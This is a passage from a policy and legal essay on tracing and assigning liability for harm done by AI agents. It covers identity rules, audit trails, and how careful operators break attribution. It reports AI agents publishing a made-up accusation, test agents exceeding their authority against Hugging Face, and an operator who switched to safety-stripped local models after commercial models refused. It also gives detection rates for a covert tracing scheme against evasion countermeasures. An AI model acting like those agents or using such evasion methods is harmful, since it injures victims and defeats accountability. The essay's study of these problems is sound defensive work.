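*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that high-risk agents can't currently meet the Act's essential requirements if their behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. It advises providers to begin with a full inventory of an agent's external actions, data flows and connected systems, and the people it affects. An investigator could also use this inventory to work out where to look for records.

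The United States had no federal law on AI identity as of April 2026, according to Otsuka and colleagues. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had published a concept paper on the subject, which they considered sound but lacking in practical guidance. In February, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation started an initiative on standards for agents.

Singapore's recommendations are more specific. Its media and technology regulator, IMDA, advises organisations to make agents' actions traceable through identity management and access controls, and to define each party's responsibilities, including those of outside vendors. IMDA updated this guidance on May 20, 2026. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the new version treats logging, monitoring and human approvals as core components of an agent,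 and separates the duties of platform providers from those of companies that build applications on their platforms. If the copywriting company followed this advice, it would probably still have the assistant's order, but the guidance is not law.

### Who is responsible once the operator is known

Even if all the records survive and the restaurant can prove that Dana's instruction led to the post, that doesn't make the accusation her fault. She may not have ordered it. MJ Rathbun's operator, for example, denied ordering the attack on Scott Shambaugh.

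If Dana wrote "say the food made us ill", she ordered the lie. If she asked for an honest review and told the assistant to show her the draft, but the writer published it without waiting, she did about as much as anyone could expect. It's harder to judge if she wrote "make them regret it", turned off approvals and went on holiday. She didn't order that particular accusation, but she gave a hostile instruction and made sure nobody would check the result.

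To tell these cases apart, a court needs her instructions, the permissions she gave and evidence of who was supervising. A job title isn't enough to prove supervision. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, notes that companies tend to offer an organisation chart as proof of human oversight. Adequate evidence would name the reviewer and show what authority they had, when they were supposed to step in and what happened when the system misbehaved.

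The Hugging Face records are much better evidence of what OpenAI ordered than of how careful it was. The agents' instructions limited them to the specified vulnerability, which supports the statement in OpenAI's technical report that their actions were "unintended". But OpenAI had disabled some safeguards for the test, and METR's agreement with the company excluded the question of whether its safeguards were adequate. California's lawsuit depends heavily on that question, because the state argues OpenAI should have foreseen the attack, not that it ordered it.

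There are reasonable arguments for holding each of the companies in Dana's case liable. Her firm started the chain and wanted the review, and companies can't easily escape responsibility by blaming their software. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares, rejecting the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. But Air Canada had put the chatbot on its own website, while Dana may never have heard of the copywriting company. Employers are generally liable for what their employees do at work, but not for everything an independent contractor does. The assistant is more like an employee, and the writer is more like a contractor.

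The copywriting company was the writer's operator and, under the AI Act, its deployer. It chose the model, wrote the standing instructions and could have required a human to check any accusation against a named business. Its best defence would be that the order already contained the lie, but the company still published a serious claim without checking it.

Of the three, only the developer of the writer's model can change how often the model produces made-up information. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has argued that developers of advanced AI should face strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness, for some of the harm their systems cause. The objection is that a developer can't supervise every customer. In 2025, a Georgia court rejected a defamation claim against OpenAI by the radio host Mark Walters, whom ChatGPT had falsely described to a journalist as accused of embezzlement.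 The court relied partly on OpenAI's warnings that ChatGPT makes mistakes, and the journalist hadn't believed the accusation. People reading a restaurant review get no such warning, so the restaurant would have a stronger case than Walters on that point.

Otsuka and colleagues say that no jurisdiction has a liability framework for autonomous agents, and that the AI Act doesn't assign responsibility when an agent exceeds its authority. Despite this gap, courts can settle simple disputes with ordinary law, as the Air Canada case shows. Responsibility is hardest to assign when several companies each contributed to what went wrong.

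A sensible rule for those cases would let the victim claim first from whoever operated the agent that caused the harm. Here that is the copywriting company, which the restaurant can identify from the review site's record alone. The copywriting company could then recover the money from Dana's firm if the lie was in the order, or from the developer if the model was defective. It would have a strong reason to keep orders for longer than 30 days, because without the order it would have to pay the whole bill. If the operator had no money, the victim should be able to claim from the company that hired it.

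## Where identity checks and audit trails fail against careful actors

The copywriting company in Dana's case is easy to sue because it has an office and a bank account and wants to keep its customers. A careful actor gives a victim far fewer ways to find or sue them.

The case for relying on identity checks and audit trails has five premises, one for each link of attribution:

1. The victim can tell which agent did the harm.
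2. The agent ran on an account that some company has on record.
3. The person named on that account is the person who ran the agent.
4. Records show what that person told the agent to do, or failed to prevent.
5. An investigator can obtain all of these records.

The argument that the victim can find somebody to hold accountable depends on all five being true, so a careful actor can escape accountability if even one is false.

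### Attacks from somebody else's address

The first premise holds up fairly well, because even a careful actor's agent has to do something to the victim's computers, and a victim with good logs can see it. Hugging Face reconstructed much of what the intruding agents did before it knew whose they were, and Google connected an attack to a particular piece of software without knowing who ran it.

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) is a design for identifying agents that deal with several organisations. One of its aims is to make every action traceable to an agent's identity and model, but this can work only for agents whose operators enrol them, so a victim shouldn't expect a harmful agent's actions to be signed. The design's list of threats includes stolen certificates, malicious insiders and agents that delegate powers without permission, so even within the scheme a valid credential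 doesn't guarantee an honest user.

Network addresses are a worse guide. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* reports finding 175,108 servers in 130 countries, over 293 days, that ran Ollama, a program for running open-weight models on your own hardware, and that anyone on the internet could reach. Many were on home connections, and SentinelLABS warns that attackers could use them to make their own traffic look like an ordinary household's. An investigator who traced the address would then find someone like Karen, the innocent owner of the hijacked computer in Lin's scenario. Police should treat an address as a lead, and the machine's owner needs a quick way to show that a stranger was using it.

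### Agents without a provider

The second premise fails completely when the operator runs an open-weight model on his own hardware, because no company has an account to find. He can still use a capable model. In November 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones.

A year later, *BOSSAI*, by the security company Acronis, described a man who had made this move. He set up twelve AI agents and targeted hundreds of organisations in eleven countries. Commercial models helped him build the system but repeatedly refused to attack anything, and several asked him to prove that his request was legal. He turned to models on his own machines whose safety training had been removed. According to The Hacker News' *Taiwan-Based Hacker Used BOSSAI AI Agents to Steal Taipei Emergency Dispatch Records* (2026),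 the agents collected data or got into systems at about ten organisations in Taiwan, Mexico and Thailand. They took emergency dispatch records covering seven districts of Taipei.

Most of the attacking left no logs with any provider. The researchers still found the operator because he had left his own server open to the internet. It held more than 90,000 files, including his command history, his agents' conversations and his victims' data. The researchers were highly confident that he was one person based in Hualien City, in eastern Taiwan. About 100,000 people live there, so the location was a good lead but did not identify him.

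On November 17, Radar Digital's *Taiwan investigates ambulance data theft using AI* (2026) reported that the Taiwanese authorities had identified three suspects and detained two. The authorities suspect the group of using AI agents to steal ambulance data and selling it to funeral homes. The similarity between the crimes isn't enough to show that the man in Hualien is one of the three. If the allegation is true, selling the data may have been riskier for the group than stealing it, because every funeral home that bought it could be a witness.

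Another operator seems to have made the same mistake with a server. VULONE's *China-Linked Hackers Targeted Governments Across Asia. We Hacked Their Infrastructure* attributes 66 AI-driven intrusions in sixteen days to a single "China-linked" operator whose server leaked onto the open internet. VULONE sells security products and has a reason to make this sound dramatic, and "China-linked" is too broad to identify a person. Both cases became public because the operators made mistakes, so we can't infer from them how many other operators avoided detection.

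Stricter identity checks at AI companies can't close this gap. Governments could put duties on developers when they release open-weight models, and there are few enough of these developers for this to be practical. SentinelLABS found that Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 were the top three model families however it counted. But such duties would affect only future releases, since nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

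### Activity spread over several companies

An operator who uses AI providers may use more than one, as MJ Rathbun's operator did. Chocron and colleagues cite a more serious case, in which a lone operator used Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 together to break into several Mexican government bodies. The operator had accounts with both providers, but each provider could see only its own part of the activity, and the victims could see neither account.

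Chocron and colleagues propose a way to get from the victim's evidence to the right account, which works a little like a marked banknote:

1. An authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, puts something distinctive where the agent will read it.
2. It notes when the agent reads it.
3. It asks a provider to search the logs for that short period.
4. If the mark is there, the provider identifies the session and the account.

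For Dana's agent, the mark could be a reference code in the restaurant's confirmation message. When operators weren't trying to hide, a search found every code that had reached the model. Against operators who might hide, the researchers put the mark in the meaning and style of the text instead of a code. They then tested it against operators who knew how the scheme worked and took countermeasures:

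| What the agent was doing | Marked sessions found, no countermeasures | Marked sessions found, with countermeasures | Unmarked sessions that matched by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading web pages | 97% | 94% | 10.6% |
| Holding conversations | 96% | 19% | 1.5% |
| Solving hacking exercises | 96% | 71% | 3.6% |

The version with five marks per conversation found only 19%, but one with nine still found 85%. Countermeasures to avoid detection also cut the agents' success rate in the hacking exercises from 39% to 17% in one set of runs and from 31% to 9% in another.

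Even a low rate of mistaken matches is a worry. If a provider searches 10,000 innocent conversations and 1.5% of them match, it will find 150 innocent sessions alongside the guilty one. Providers should therefore investigate a match before suspending anyone. The scheme also needs a provider with logs, so it couldn't have traced the Hualien operator's local models.

Someone would also need the authority to ask every large provider the same question, and to ask several at once when an operator has split the work among them. Otherwise each company could truthfully report that its own part looked minor.

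### Accounts that name the wrong person

A stolen key makes the third premise false, and the result is particularly bad because the account leads to a real person who wasn't involved. This was true of the owners of the API keys that agents used on the FBI's crime-statistics site. Researchers told Nolan that "almost anyone could acquire these API keys", since some owners guarded them badly.

Criminals also exploit AI models that people carelessly leave exposed. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes attackers who built an AI agent to take over such models, which they used to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency. The owner of a hijacked model pays for the computing and may also be the first person the police contact.

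Shared keys, which are common according to Otsuka and colleagues, cause a milder version of this problem even when no key is stolen. Short-lived keys that work for only one agent and one task would help with both problems, and companies can adopt them without collecting identity documents.

False and borrowed identities are harder to deal with because the check succeeds. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) lists AI-assisted identity fraud by North Korea among the threats that companies' existing identity systems can't handle. This kind of fraud is well documented in hiring. Christina Chapman of Arizona helped North Korean programmers get remote work at more than 300 American companies using the stolen identities of 68 Americans. American employers have to check new employees' identity documents, but a check is much less useful when someone is using a real person's identity.

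In 2025 a court sentenced Chapman to eight and a half years in prison. The scheme needed someone in the United States, and that was the person the police could reach. Prosecuting such helpers is probably the most useful response to borrowed identities, since a government that wants thousands of false employees or agent accounts needs many helpers. Prosecution is less effective against one person who needs one account.

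### Responsibility and missing records

On the fourth premise, a serious criminal may be worse off than Dana. Her instruction to "make them regret it" could have meant several things, but someone who builds twelve hacking agents and points them at hundreds of organisations will find it much harder to claim a misunderstanding. The Hualien operator had told his agents not to bother him, so he may not have known about every break-in as it happened. That is unlikely to help him in court, because he chose the targets.

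Evidence of what a careful actor told his agents is hard to get. A respectable company keeps its instructions because a customer or regulator may ask for them. A careful actor has no such customer or regulator, so a law that requires operators to keep logs will work only on those who intend to obey it. It makes more sense to put the duty on providers, platforms and payment firms, which have less reason to protect the operator. Even then, the name they produce may belong to a straw principal, someone who agreed to take the blame.

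Those companies don't keep their records forever, which is a problem for the fifth premise. Chocron and colleagues assume that providers keep logs only for a limited time, so an investigator who started as late as Gary Alford did might find that every company had followed the rules and deleted its logs.

Published cases probably understate this problem, because investigators have little to publish when a missing log ends their work. Records can be incomplete even when everyone cooperates, as METR found with the transcripts of the Hugging Face intrusion.

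Keeping every customer's conversations for three years would help, but it would also create a huge store of private material that thieves and governments would want. A better compromise would be to keep the link between an account and its owner for years, delete the conversations much sooner, and let an investigator ask for a quick hold on deleting one account's records while the legal paperwork is completed.

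### Countries that don't cooperate

An investigator who knows which company to ask may still get nothing if the company is in a country that won't help. The clearest recent example doesn't involve AI agents. In the FBI's *Chinese Government-linked Cyber Threat Actors Combine Automated and Hands-on Hacking Tools* (2026), agencies from seven countries say that a Chinese company, Integrity Technology Group, enabled hackers who steal data around the world. The US Treasury had sanctioned the company in January 2025, but 21 months later the agencies were still advising potential victims on how to defend themselves.

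Attribution had gone about as far as it could without the Chinese government's cooperation. Sanctions can freeze a company's American assets and deter some of its customers, but they can't bring anyone to court in New York or obtain server logs.

Countries can obstruct investigations without meaning to. Kurtz and Krawiecka find conflicts they call irreconcilable between the American, European and Chinese rules on AI identity, so a company that wants to help investigators may have to choose which country's law to break. Arbel and colleagues hope countries will recognize each other's agent registrations under agreements like those on international banking. They admit this will be slow, and think rules in a few large economies would push others to follow. That seems plausible for countries that want to trade, but a country that shelters hackers because they are useful has much less reason to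 join.

### Multiplying the five links

Suppose each of the five links holds 90% of the time. If they are independent, the chance that all five hold is:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.59

Even with links this good, two harmful acts in five would end with nobody to hold accountable. Now suppose that a careful actor reduces two of them, the link to the account and the link to the person, to 30% each:

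0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.066

In this illustration, the whole chain now works less than 7% of the time, although three of its five links are as good as before. Nobody has measured the real figures.

Independence means that when one link holds, the odds for the others don't change. Without that assumption, the same five links at 90% each could give anything from 50% for the whole chain, if no two links ever failed in the same case, to 90%, if they always failed together. With two links at 30%, the range is zero to 30%.

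Real failures probably cluster, because the same person causes them. Suppose that 90 of 100 operators are careless and ten are careful, and that every link holds for the careless ones and fails for the careful ones. Each link then holds 90% of the time, and so does the whole chain, compared with 59% if the failures were independent. A regulator could report a 90% success rate without having caught any of the ten careful operators, the people it was most worried about.

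The calculation also leaves out accidental traces, which can lead to a person without going through the chain. If the careful actor has a separate 20% chance of making a mistake that is enough to identify him and prove the case, his total risk is about 25%, and most of it comes from the mistake.

### Whether checks push offenders elsewhere

Supporters of identity checks can still argue that checks make crime harder and give criminals more chances to make mistakes. The Hualien case partly supports them. Acronis found that his local models were less effective than the commercial ones and short of computing power. The agents made many mistakes and produced more output than he could easily handle. They also skipped a Honduran military base because they classified it as outside their task. Having to run his own servers also meant that he could leave one open.

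However, he switched to local models because the commercial models refused to attack, not because he was asked to identify himself. The case shows that an offender will switch tools when a provider blocks him, and that switching puts him at a disadvantage. It doesn't show how many would switch to avoid an identity check. The disadvantage may also shrink. If open-weight models stay less than a year behind, an offender who gives up the best model can get an equally good, unsupervised one within a year.

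Strict checks could reduce the number of offenders whom investigators identify. Suppose 100 serious offenders use commercial models, and investigators can identify 20 of them from providers' existing records. If a strict check raises the rate to 50% among those who stay, but investigators identify only 5% of those who switch to local models, they will identify fewer than 20 in total when more than two-thirds switch.

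| Offenders who leave | Identified among those who stay | Identified among those who leave | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| 40 | 30 | 2 | 32 |
| 80 | 10 | 4 | 14 |

In this example, the check hinders identification more than it helps once about two thirds of the offenders leave. The 80 who left might still do less damage than before, because they have worse tools. Whether the check is worthwhile depends on how much worse those tools are, and a government should try to find out before imposing a strict check on everyone.

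The Hualien operator built his system with commercial models, so their providers may well have useful records of him. If an identity check had kept him away, those records would not exist.

Honest people are less able to switch to a system that doesn't check identity. A woman planning to leave a violent husband probably won't set up a model server at home to avoid a passport check, so a strict check on everyone could burden her more than it burdens a determined criminal.

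### Careless operators and ordinary harm

Another reply is that most harm may come from careless people, so a system that fails against careful ones could still be well worth having. Many of the known incidents fit this. Nobody has suggested that OpenAI wanted its agents to take over a German wiki, and Dana didn't mean to ruin a restaurant's Friday night.

The claim that careless operators cause most of the harm is difficult to test, because nobody can sort unattributed incidents into careless and careful ones. The answer also depends on whether you count incidents or losses. A careful thief could steal half a million dollars in one night, as much as a thousand abandoned restaurant bookings cost at $500 each.

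The reply is a good reason to have audit trails. A careless operator usually has an account in their own name and hasn't tampered with anything, so the trail should usually lead to them. But it is a weaker reason for strict identity checks, because a payment card is often enough to find people who aren't hiding.

### Refusing agents without identification

Websites and banks don't have to trace an unidentified agent if they refuse to deal with it. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) recommends that firms know who owns or operates an agent, how much it may spend and how to withdraw its authority. Arbel and colleagues want the law to go further. Agents that do business with the public would have to carry credentials from a registry, and businesses would have to check those credentials or risk sharing the liability. The businesses wouldn't normally see the owner's name.

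This remedy is promising where a criminal needs something from a business willing to refuse. Carl Force, for example, needed an exchange to turn his bitcoins into dollars.

Arbel and colleagues themselves explain why voluntary refusal won't be enough. Someone hit by an AI-driven car never had a chance to refuse it, and an agent can present false credentials. Some businesses would rather not look closely, and others prefer anonymous customers, for which their example is Silk Road. A legal duty to check would help with the businesses that don't look, because they would be penalized for not checking. It would not help the person hit by the car, and it is very unlikely that a law would have made Silk Road's vendors check credentials.

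Intruders don't normally ask for service either, but simply refusing access can still stop some of them. The Hacker News reports that the Hualien operator's agents found a Taipei fire department platform that exposed patients' heart readings and ambulance video without a login. A password would have kept out the agents and anyone else who didn't have it, and the fire department could have set one without an agent registry.

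A harder problem is that a website has to know it is dealing with an agent. The restaurant couldn't tell that software had made Dana's booking, and a careful actor has good reason to make an agent look like a person. A website can let in visitors who seem human, in which case the rule mostly affects honest agents, or it can make everyone prove that they are human or show a credential. The second option stops more criminals, but it also imposes new checks on people acting for themselves, which Arbel and colleagues say their proposal would not do.

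They also expect unregistered AI systems to struggle to get computing power, because sellers will prefer customers they can sue. This would strongly constrain an agent that had to buy its computing power on the open market. But the man in Hualien used his own hardware, and SentinelLABS found thousands of exposed servers that an attacker could use without paying. Nearly half of all the servers it found advertised the ability to call outside tools, which an agent needs to act.

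### Making someone identifiable pay

If the careful actor can't be reached, the law could make someone else pay for the harm. Participants in the workshop described by the Institute for Security and Technology saw value in assigning responsibility in advance, for example through strict liability, so that each company would know which risks it bore and could price them. Arbel and colleagues propose a new kind of company, owned by people and run by AI systems. It could be sued in its own name, and its assets could pay for harm its agents did.

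Both ideas work well when the agent belongs to a business like the copywriting company. A careful actor wouldn't register a company, or would register one with no assets. The identifiable parties might then be the owner of a hijacked server, the developer of an open-weight model, and the organisation whose weak security let the agents in. Each could perhaps have done something to prevent the harm. But a hobbyist who forgot to protect a server can't pay for a stolen hospital database, and the developer may be in a country that wouldn't enforce a court judgment.

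Liability would give developers a reason to think harder before releasing a model. It could also stop smaller developers from publishing models at all, including those that researchers and hospitals run on their own machines for privacy. A narrower rule would hold developers liable for skipping reasonable tests and precautions, rather than for everything others later do with the model.

Insurance can compensate victims even when nobody finds the culprit. British drivers already pay, through a levy on their insurers, for the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which compensates people injured by uninsured and untraced drivers. A fund for victims of untraceable agents could work the same way. If ten million customers of AI companies each paid $2 a year, about the price of an automated document check in the earlier example, the fund would raise $20 million a year.

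That would cover the losses from many empty restaurant tables, but far too little of the damage from a major attack on a hospital system. It would also make honest customers pay for what careful criminals did. The fund would need some proof that an agent caused the loss, or people would blame untraceable agents for losses they had caused themselves. And it would not deter criminals, because they would pay nothing.
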